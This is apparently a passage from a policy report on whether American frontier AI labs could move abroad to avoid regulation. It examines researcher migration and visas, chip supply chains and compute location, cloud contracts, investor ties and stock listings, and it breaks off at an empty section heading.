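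Sheehan and Zhuang studied researchers who were already in the United States. Their sample was 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Those years included visa delays, investigations of Chinese scientists and pandemic travel bans, so the result is quite strong evidence that established researchers are unlikely to leave even under pressure.

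With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. The people in the sample had also already succeeded in the United States by 2019, so they had more reason to stay than someone arriving now. Even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

The two sets of findings are consistent once arrivals and departures are treated separately. A country can stop admitting foreign researchers and still keep most of those it already has for a long time. Losing 13 of 100 people over six years is a loss of about 2.3 percent a year. If departures continued at that rate and nobody new came, 79 of the original 100 would remain after ten years.

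But AI labs are growing, so being unable to expand is a bigger problem for them than for a mature industry. Anthropic, whose staff has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, could hire from rivals, but the American labs cannot all grow that way at once. A visa restriction therefore affects a lab's next few thousand hires long before it affects its current staff.

Fewer Chinese researchers seem to be coming to the United States in the first place. Sheehan and Zhuang report that between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. DeepSeek's staff fit this pattern. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote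 the company's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had gone back to China.

The method relies on the affiliations that researchers list on publications, so it can miss jobs that produced no papers, and DeepSeek may not be typical of Chinese labs. Still, American visa policy is hard to blame for DeepSeek's success, since most of the team apparently never left China. Better visas might have kept some of the quarter who had been to America. China's universities and companies had become good enough for the rest to do frontier work without emigrating.

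The broadest recent study suggests more movement than Sheehan and Zhuang found. *Talent in, Talent out*, a report by Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni for the European think tank interface, uses professional profiles of 1.6 million technical AI workers collected by the data company Revelio Labs. Among American workers who changed jobs, the share who took a job abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent by 2025. For the first time in years, more AI workers moved from the United States to Europe than the other way. The share of the American AI workforce with a first degree from China fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the share with an Indian degree rose from 15.6 to 19.0 percent.

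The first figure covers only people who changed jobs, so it can rise because fewer workers find new jobs at home. The drop in the Chinese-trained share seems too large to reflect departures alone. If the total workforce had stayed the same size, more than a quarter of its Chinese-trained members would have left within a year, compared with about 2 percent a year in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. Growth in the number of other workers probably explains part of the drop, and changes in who keeps an online profile may explain some of the rest. The study also counts many software and data professionals who have never trained a large model, so it is better evidence about the general market for AI skills than about the few thousand people frontier labs depend on.

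### What companies do when they cannot get visas

A company that cannot bring a worker to the United States may employ them abroad instead. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) tested this by matching visa records with government data on American multinationals and their foreign subsidiaries.

Companies that apply for many H-1Bs may also be expanding abroad for other reasons, so Glennon used two methods to separate out the effect of the visas. First, she compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1Bs with companies that had not, before and after the annual limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Second, she used years in which the government received too many applications and chose among them by lottery. Two similar companies could then end up with different numbers of workers by chance, so any later difference in their foreign hiring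 is likely to be an effect of the visas.

Both approaches showed that restrictions increased employment abroad. Companies enlarged their subsidiaries and opened new ones, mainly in China, India and Canada. Many of the refused workers came from China and India, while Canada is close by and admits skilled workers more readily. On average, a company added roughly 0.4 jobs abroad for each visa it failed to get, and the most international companies added about 0.9. Microsoft had done this openly in 2007, when it announced a development centre in Vancouver partly for people it could not bring to the United States.

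This is the best causal evidence that a government can accidentally push skilled technology work abroad. Frontier labs look like the companies at the upper end of Glennon's range, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have research offices abroad where they could place people. But her data cover multinationals in an earlier period, and mostly more ordinary technical work. A lab may also try harder to get an O-1 visa for a researcher it badly wants than a software company would for one of several hundred programmers.

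The companies Glennon studied kept their headquarters and operations in the United States while growing abroad. An AI lab can do the same, with its foreign staff working remotely on computers in American data centres, so even a large shift of hiring abroad would leave most of the lab under American law.

### Countries competing for researchers

Several governments have tried to turn America's restrictions to their advantage:

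- **Britain** has a Global Talent visa that lets recognised researchers come without a job offer. In June 2025 the government added a £54 million fund to bring over 60 to 80 researchers.
- **Canada** offered 10,000 work permits to holders of American H-1Bs in July 2023 and received enough applications within two days. Its November 2025 budget set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers, and promised H-1B holders a faster route into the country.
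- **The EU** announced €500 million for 2025–27 under its Choose Europe initiative. It also agreed a framework with India in January 2026 that will open legal routes for Indian professionals in fields including IT and research, as Pal and colleagues describe.
- **China** introduced the K visa in October 2025 for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without an employer. It also restricts foreign travel by some of its AI researchers.

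Canada's experience in 2023 shows that many foreign workers in the United States would like a second option. But applying for a permit is much easier than moving, and many applicants may have wanted it as insurance. The British fund provides between £675,000 and £900,000 per researcher over several years, including the cost of their teams. That is generous for a university, but frontier labs have offered famous researchers far more. The fund will probably attract mostly academics who have lost their American grants, and few researchers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

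The AI Index data show no large inflow to these countries by 2025. The figures convert to a yearly net gain of about 60 AI authors and inventors for Britain, and net losses of about 85 for Canada and about 30 for Germany. The United States still had a net gain of about 310 in its worst year for a decade. Some of the new schemes had barely begun, so later figures may differ.

### Visas compared with safety rules

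Visa policy has very probably moved more AI talent so far than safety rules have. Glennon's study shows that visa limits cause companies to hire abroad. In recent migration data, the net American gain was about 3,600 people lower in 2025 than in 2022, a large change in the direction that tighter limits would produce. If visa policy caused only a tenth of that drop, it redirected about 360 researchers in a year, more than the Hoover study of DeepSeek covered. Nobody has measured an effect near that size from an AI safety rule, and no frontier lab is known to have moved its research staff abroad because of one.

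It is unclear how much of the drop visa policy caused. The 2022 peak may include people the pandemic had delayed. Technology companies then laid off many workers, the Trump administration cut science funding, and Chinese labs became more attractive employers. Most of the people involved never came to the United States, so American labs lost out on them, but they are not examples of researchers leaving.

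Comparing visa policy with safety rules is also somewhat unfair to opponents of the rules. A visa refusal stops a particular person from taking a particular job, while the safety laws passed so far are at most a few years old and mostly require companies to test and report on their models. Visa data cannot show how researchers would respond to a harsher rule, such as a ban on large training runs. But a government worried about losing AI researchers to other countries could do more to keep them by granting them visas than by dropping a disclosure law.

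## Where the chips and data centres are, and how far they can move

Moving a lab's compute abroad is much harder than hiring people there. Several governments can interrupt the chip supply chain, and the largest data centres need as much electricity as a big city.

### How a chip reaches a data centre

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide as much as two-thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), and Google and Amazon design chips of their own. All three use other companies to manufacture their chips.

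*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress in Washington, explains what every finished AI chip needs. A foundry makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Memory companies stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the die with data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging then joins the two. TSMC, in Taiwan, has almost 90 percent of the world's leading-edge manufacturing capacity, and nearly all the leading American AI chips also use its packaging. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

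| Step | Main companies | How a government can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | Washington bans sales of a chip to a country or buyer |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The Dutch government refuses an export licence |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Seoul or Washington restricts exports |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taipei restricts exports, or Washington limits whom TSMC may serve |
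| Data centre | Hyperscalers and specialist builders | Local authorities refuse a permit or a grid connection |

Export controls require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technology can leave the country. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how American controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and foundries such as TSMC. The controls apply to factories in Taiwan because TSMC uses American equipment and software. They could in principle also apply to chips that a departing lab wanted to take with it.

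Some chips have got past the export controls. RAND blames a large failure in 2024 on TSMC's lack of basic due diligence. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, the Chinese company Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### Where the compute is and who owns it

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* derives these figures from customs records and data on domestic production. Epoch AI also estimates that the five big American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

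The five hyperscalers' 71 percent and the 72 percent located in the United States are similar by coincidence. Microsoft's chips in Ireland count only towards the hyperscalers' share, while SpaceX's chips in Memphis count only towards the American share because SpaceX is not one of the five.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by taking the main chip designers' sales and dividing them among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues instead searched public sources for individual machines and recorded each one's location. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites a much lower American share from Synergy Research Group, which counts large data centres of every kind.

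| What they counted | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips ended up, 2022–26 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Who owned AI chips, end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Where reported AI supercomputers stood, March 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| Data centre capacity of all kinds, 2025 | 54% | no figure | Synergy, in Richardson and colleagues |

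The estimates for China range from 5 to 15 percent. The 5 percent figure leaves out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's central estimate is that these would add about 3 percentage points. Customs data may include some of them, which would help explain why the customs-based estimate is higher, at 10 percent. The 15 percent figure comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and depends on what owners make public. Google, for example, publishes little about its own chips. The customs-based estimate is probably the best guide to where the chips are, though it can't show who uses them.

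Counting power instead of chips would also overstate China's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power (the power for the servers themselves) and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, or about 480 H100s per megawatt. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the capacity of about 1,240 H100s per megawatt because its chips are much better.

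### What it would take to move a gigawatt

Labs already work far from their chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, based in San Francisco, uses a data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The chips within a training cluster need fast connections to each other, but the lab's staff can be anywhere. Customers barely notice the distance either. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Compute therefore ties a lab to a country's laws, power supply and access to chips much more than it ties the lab to a city.

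Power is the main limit on where a large data centre can go. American AI data centres may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average American generation and 2.5 percent of China's, but 25 percent of Japan's, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Japan, France and Britain could not host the whole American industry, but they could host a few very large sites, which might be enough for one lab.

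Abilene is a useful example of a one-gigawatt site because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows its construction building by building. It has eight buildings with 824 megawatts of IT power between them. Cooling and other equipment typically raise a site's total power by a factor of about 1.3, which gives

824 MW × 1.3 ≈ 1,070 MW

- **Chips:** Epoch AI puts about 50,000 Nvidia chips in the first building, so eight similar buildings would hold about 400,000. Together they have the capacity of just over a million H100s. A separate estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce, in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, has a server with 72 of Nvidia's newer chips drawing about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 824 megawatts would run about 420,000 chips.
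- **Cost:** The site cost an estimated $31.2 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) attributes about $30 billion of every $44 billion in a typical project to IT hardware. Abilene would then have about $21 billion of hardware, which could move, and $10 billion of buildings, cooling and power equipment, most of which could not.
- **Time:** Builders began clearing land at the end of May 2024. The first building started work 16 months later, and the last two probably did so in November 2026, after 29 months.

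Other American sites have taken, or are expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. The shortest time is xAI's projection of 12 months for Colossus 2. A lab starting abroad would also need permits. In the United States, for instance, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces extra requirements, and a gigawatt of diesel generators could pass that limit within hours.

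Suppose OpenAI and Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, built a replacement site abroad and then shipped the hardware there. They could keep the old site running during construction, and another company would probably take over the empty buildings. But the chips would be idle during shipping and installation. If that took three months and the hardware had a useful life of five years, the idle time would waste about $1.1 billion of its value. If moving saved the lab $100 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, it would need over ten years to recover this loss alone.

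Buying new chips for the foreign site would avoid the gap, but they are in short supply. IFP reports that in late 2025 demand for TSMC's most advanced production was three times its capacity, and that all three big HBM makers had sold out through 2026. Some customers were offering double the usual price.

Growth makes compute more mobile than these figures suggest. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a lab's total capacity grew at that rate and it put every new chip abroad, the foreign share after two years would be

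1 − 1/2.5² = 84 percent

As with researchers and visas, the existing stock of chips is hard to move, but a government or company can redirect new additions fairly quickly. A lab could put new chips in another country without moving its existing ones, but only if that country had enough power, finished buildings and permission to import the chips.

### The Gulf before and after the Iran war

In mid-2025 the Gulf states looked like the most promising alternative because they had money, cheap energy and a record of building quickly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that the United Arab Emirates took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States took.

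The US was slow to approve chip exports to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. The UAE's first shipment did not arrive until May 2026, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

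By then the region was at war. American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February, and Iranian drones and missiles then hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in late July, when Just Security reported another strike on Amazon's sites in Bahrain. Its analysts assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent rise in the cost of everything except IT equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Under those fairly mild assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

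The largest project is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI to use. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects a gigawatt of IT power by January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. Insurance at 0.5 percent of that cost would add $190 million a year. Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts in December 2026, but its latest high-resolution image of the site dates from November 2025, before the war, so the project could be well behind that schedule.

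In July 2026 the United States made it easier to send chips to the UAE. The American export control agency's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), gave the country's support for the war as one reason. Just Security called the UAE's access "near-unfettered", which seems too strong because only approved entities can receive advanced chips without a licence, as two law firm papers explain, Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A lab moving there would need one of those entities as its host, and a later administration could reverse the rule. Moving to the Gulf is therefore a poor way to escape American policy, even if the region becomes a good place for American companies to build.

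### Europe and American-run data centres elsewhere

The EU had only about 4 percent of reported AI computing capacity in July 2025, based on data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). If China is excluded because information on its future projects is scarce, the US had 83 percent and the EU 5 percent. If companies built everything they had announced, the US share would fall to 54 percent by 2030 and the EU share to 3 percent, while the share held by other countries would grow.

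Announced plans are weak evidence of what companies will build. The Federal Reserve's economists also included projects without a date in the 2030 total, and they published before the Iran war. Still, the plans suggest that companies see room for far more compute outside the United States. A lab trying to escape safety rules is unlikely to choose Europe, since moving there would increase its exposure to the EU's AI Act.

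A data centre built abroad may still be within American legal reach, because international law lets a government claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad as well as over activity on its territory. To find out how often this could apply to data centres outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool and then checking the sources by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but 48 percent by investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, they operated 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of all projects by value.

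The true American share could be higher, because projects worth 36 percent of the total had no identified operator. Among projects with a known operator, American companies had 75 percent of the value. But the data end in 2024, mix planned with existing sites, and use investment as a stand-in for compute. A legal claim is also weaker than control, since the host government may have a claim of its own. Still, the study is good evidence that a lab renting abroad would often rent from an American company. Labs' contracts with those companies create further ties.

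### What China can get

China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output for the year will be 880,000, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million and less than the Abilene data centre alone has.

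The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and reached a similar result, putting its output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Memory is the main bottleneck for now. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the company stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Chinese foundries can't make circuits as advanced as TSMC's.

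Legal imports could add a lot. In January 2026 the United States stopped presuming it would refuse export licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best, and began reviewing applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exports can't exceed half the volume Nvidia ships to American customers, and sellers must certify that they won't reduce American supply. IFP calculated that the cap on exports would allow between 787,000 and a million H200s.

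IFP estimated that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make at home in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output is much higher, and by that estimate a million H200s would only slightly exceed one year of Huawei's production. In either case, the rule could at least roughly double China's new supply.

The Chinese government has restricted this trade too. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China when it reportedly paused production in early March 2026 to wait for Beijing's approval. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later that month that production would restart. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described shipments as stalled that spring, while Beijing pushed companies towards domestic chips.

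Smuggling has supplied perhaps a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods, one of which adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each probably sells.

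The two methods gave similar medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, but both rely on guesses about what investigators miss, with assumed detection rates ranging from 10 to 80 percent. Trade records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The central estimate is less than half the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.475 million H100 equivalents.

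Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres outside China instead of smuggling them in. American rules generally allow this, subject to checks on the customer and the use. Under this "train elsewhere" strategy, the researchers stay in Hangzhou or Beijing and use chips that could not legally enter the country. American labs could use foreign data centres in the same way if a rule restricted training at home, but they would need far more capacity than most countries can now offer.

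## How cloud contracts and investors tie labs to the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, mostly from a few American companies. Several of those companies also own shares in the labs and sell the labs' models, so a lab that wanted to leave the country would have to consider them as both suppliers and investors.

### Why most labs rent

Renting data centres spares a lab a huge upfront payment. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Building that much at the Abilene site's estimated cost per gigawatt would have cost about $55 billion, while OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Google and Meta could pay for their own chips with advertising revenue. Renting is also quicker for a lab that triples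 its capacity every year, because the hyperscalers already have land, power and chips on order.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. Together with xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, they probably used less than half. The OpenAI estimate is fairly solid because the company disclosed its power capacity. The estimates for Google and Meta are much weaker because outsiders have to guess how those companies split their compute between frontier models and choosing which posts and adverts to show users.

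Even 10 percent of the world's compute would be hard to find abroad. Only about 18 percent of AI chips have gone to countries other than the United States and China, so OpenAI would need more than half of those chips to replace its capacity. Moving will get harder if the two labs' compute keeps growing faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute grew a third faster than the world's each year, their share would double in two and a half years.

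### What OpenAI and Anthropic have signed

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. It counts contracts at face value, including upper limits that the labs may never reach. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute has come mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company in New Jersey, and Anthropic's mainly from Google and Amazon. Both labs have since added suppliers.

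Anthropic had to publish many of its contract terms to sell shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reviews them, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a higher figure for Google, based on an amended filing. OpenAI has published no such document, so much less is known about its contracts.

| Lab and supplier | Commitment | Length | Supplier's stake in the lab | How the lab can get out |
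|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | Not public | About 27% in October 2025 | Not public |
| OpenAI, Oracle | About $300 billion | Reportedly about five years from 2027 | None known | Not public |
| OpenAI, CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | To at least 2030 | None known | Not public |
| Anthropic, Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Capped at 12% | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
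| Anthropic, Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Capped at 14.99% | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Holds shares, size not disclosed | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | None known | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. Spread evenly over the contracts, this is roughly $35 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). At that rate, the minimum payments would take about three-quarters of its annual revenue. A new safety rule would presumably not count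 as a breach by the supplier, so Anthropic could not use it to end the contracts.

These payments would be ruinous if Anthropic moved somewhere its suppliers could not serve it. But none of the terms Zinner describes depends on where Anthropic's staff work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres on several continents, and a lab in London could keep training its models in Indiana. To escape the US government's authority, a lab would have to leave its American suppliers, and the contracts make that expensive. They are a much weaker obstacle to moving the head office.

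Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from at least $518 billion in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story, to $542–567 billion in Forlini and about $800 billion in Mowshowitz. They seem to differ mainly in how they treat optional purchases and estimates for later years. The $276 billion is a better guide to what Anthropic could not avoid paying its three main cloud suppliers. Even on that amount, a 1 percent rise in the price of compute would cost $2.8 billion, or 28 years of savings in the earlier invented example.

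Anthropic has some freedom to change suppliers. It can cancel the SpaceX contracts at short notice from early 2027, though SpaceX can cancel them too. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to spread its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it easier to drop any one supplier. Anthropic has also begun leasing equipment and data centres that partners will run for it, partly to rely less on cloud companies that compete with it. But all four chip designers are American, so these steps do little to loosen Anthropic's tie to the United States.

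OpenAI's contracts could be looser or tighter than Anthropic's. One known term gives Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, so an American company would keep access to the technology even if OpenAI moved its researchers abroad.

### Suppliers that invest in the labs and sell their models

Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and sells its models. In April 2026 it bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares and promised up to $15 billion more, which Zinner says comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones under its contracts with Amazon. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in some of Anthropic's compute agreements.

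The cloud companies also bring in customers. A business that already buys computing from Amazon can add Anthropic's models to the same bill. Sales through cloud marketplaces supplied nearly $8 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That was 48 percent of the company's revenue, up from 11 percent in 2023.

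Lost compute (*C*), lost capital (*K*) and lost market access (*A*) are separate terms in the inequality, but Anthropic could lose all three in a dispute with Amazon or Google. The damage might spread further, since failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements, according to the prospectus described in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). One equipment lease requires $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

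Some of the financing can be used only for chips. Broadcom, a Californian chip company, will finance up to $42 billion of the rent on equipment that it leases to Anthropic. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. Anthropic therefore could not spend it on offices in another country or on compensating staff who agreed to move there.

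The suppliers also have a lot to lose, so Amazon would have little reason to punish a move that left its $110 billion of sales intact and did not lower the value of its shares. The ownership caps, which each investor can waive for itself, make it unlikely that Amazon or Google could vote down a relocation, so their leverage comes mainly from the contracts.

OpenAI's relations with its suppliers are similar. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute for this adds about a quarter to OpenAI's total. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to sell it much more compute. OpenAI became a shareholder in CoreWeave, receiving $350 million of its shares as part of their first contract.

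### Where else a lab could raise the money

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Few places have investors who could fund that. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and $344.7 billion worldwide. That leaves about $46 billion for all other countries combined, less than OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026.

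The American figure is 23 times the Chinese one, but the comparison understates Chinese funding. Much of China's money comes through government guidance funds, which invest for a return while supporting official priorities. Lynch cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023, an average of nearly $40 billion a year. The share that went to AI is unknown.

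Private investment figures also miss money that companies spend on their own projects, such as the hedge fund High-Flyer's funding of DeepSeek and Alibaba's spending on its models. Labs can also raise money through stock market listings. The Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised roughly $600 million each. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a total of $110 billion for 40 Hong Kong listings in one quarter, but this is probably in Hong Kong dollars, or about US$14 billion.

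The American figure, too, leaves out internal spending, such as what Google and Meta spend on their own data centres. The ratio of 23 is therefore a poor measure of how much the two countries spend on AI. It is more useful as a rough guide to where a lab without a rich parent company can find outside investors, and there the United States is far ahead.

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq in November. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. Before 2026, the record was the $29.4 billion that Saudi Aramco raised in Riyadh in 2019.

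OpenAI is less far along. In June it filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Brockman said in November that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The confidential filing commits OpenAI to very little. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its filing and earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, and it can drop the plan before then.

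A listed company must publish audited accounts, describe the main risks to its business, and file its important contracts. Shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's filing came with 33 exhibits, though Rijo notes that it blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. These disclosure rules would make it hard for a listed lab to hide a planned relocation from rival recruiters for long.

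But a company does not have to be based in the United States to list its shares there. ASML, Arm and TSMC all have shares on American exchanges and head offices abroad. Anthropic could do the same after a move, and the SEC's rules would still apply to it. A lab that moved too much of its business abroad could become ineligible for the S&P 500, a share index limited to companies classed as American, and so miss out on purchases by the funds that copy the index. This would add something to *K*, but it seems unlikely to determine whether a lab moves.

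### Foreign money already in the labs

Foreign investors have invested heavily in American labs. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025 and agreed to invest another $30 billion two months later. Its stake is large enough that the reported delay to OpenAI's listing hurt SoftBank too, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

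These investors might well support the same labs in London or Abu Dhabi, so capital is a weaker tie than compute. A lab that moved abroad could keep many of its American shareholders. It would probably have more trouble replacing the money that Amazon and Google have linked to compute contracts.

Mistral shows that a lab can raise money in Europe, though on a smaller scale. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so Mistral's whole round would have paid for about a month of that. That was enough to keep a good European lab going, but it is poor evidence that Europe could finance a leading American lab.

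Governments also attach conditions to foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews deals that would give a foreigner control of an American company. It can also review smaller stakes in sensitive technology companies if the investor gets a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. This is probably one reason Gulf funds have mostly accepted small stakes with little control. Britain's own screening law lists AI as a sensitive sector, so a lab that moved there would still face checks on its investors.

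American rules also restrict investment abroad. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from most private investments in Chinese companies that develop the largest AI models. A lab that moved to China would lose access to most new American funding. The United States also bargains over where foreign money goes. Under a deal announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it builds at home with American chips.

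### Leaving California without leaving the country

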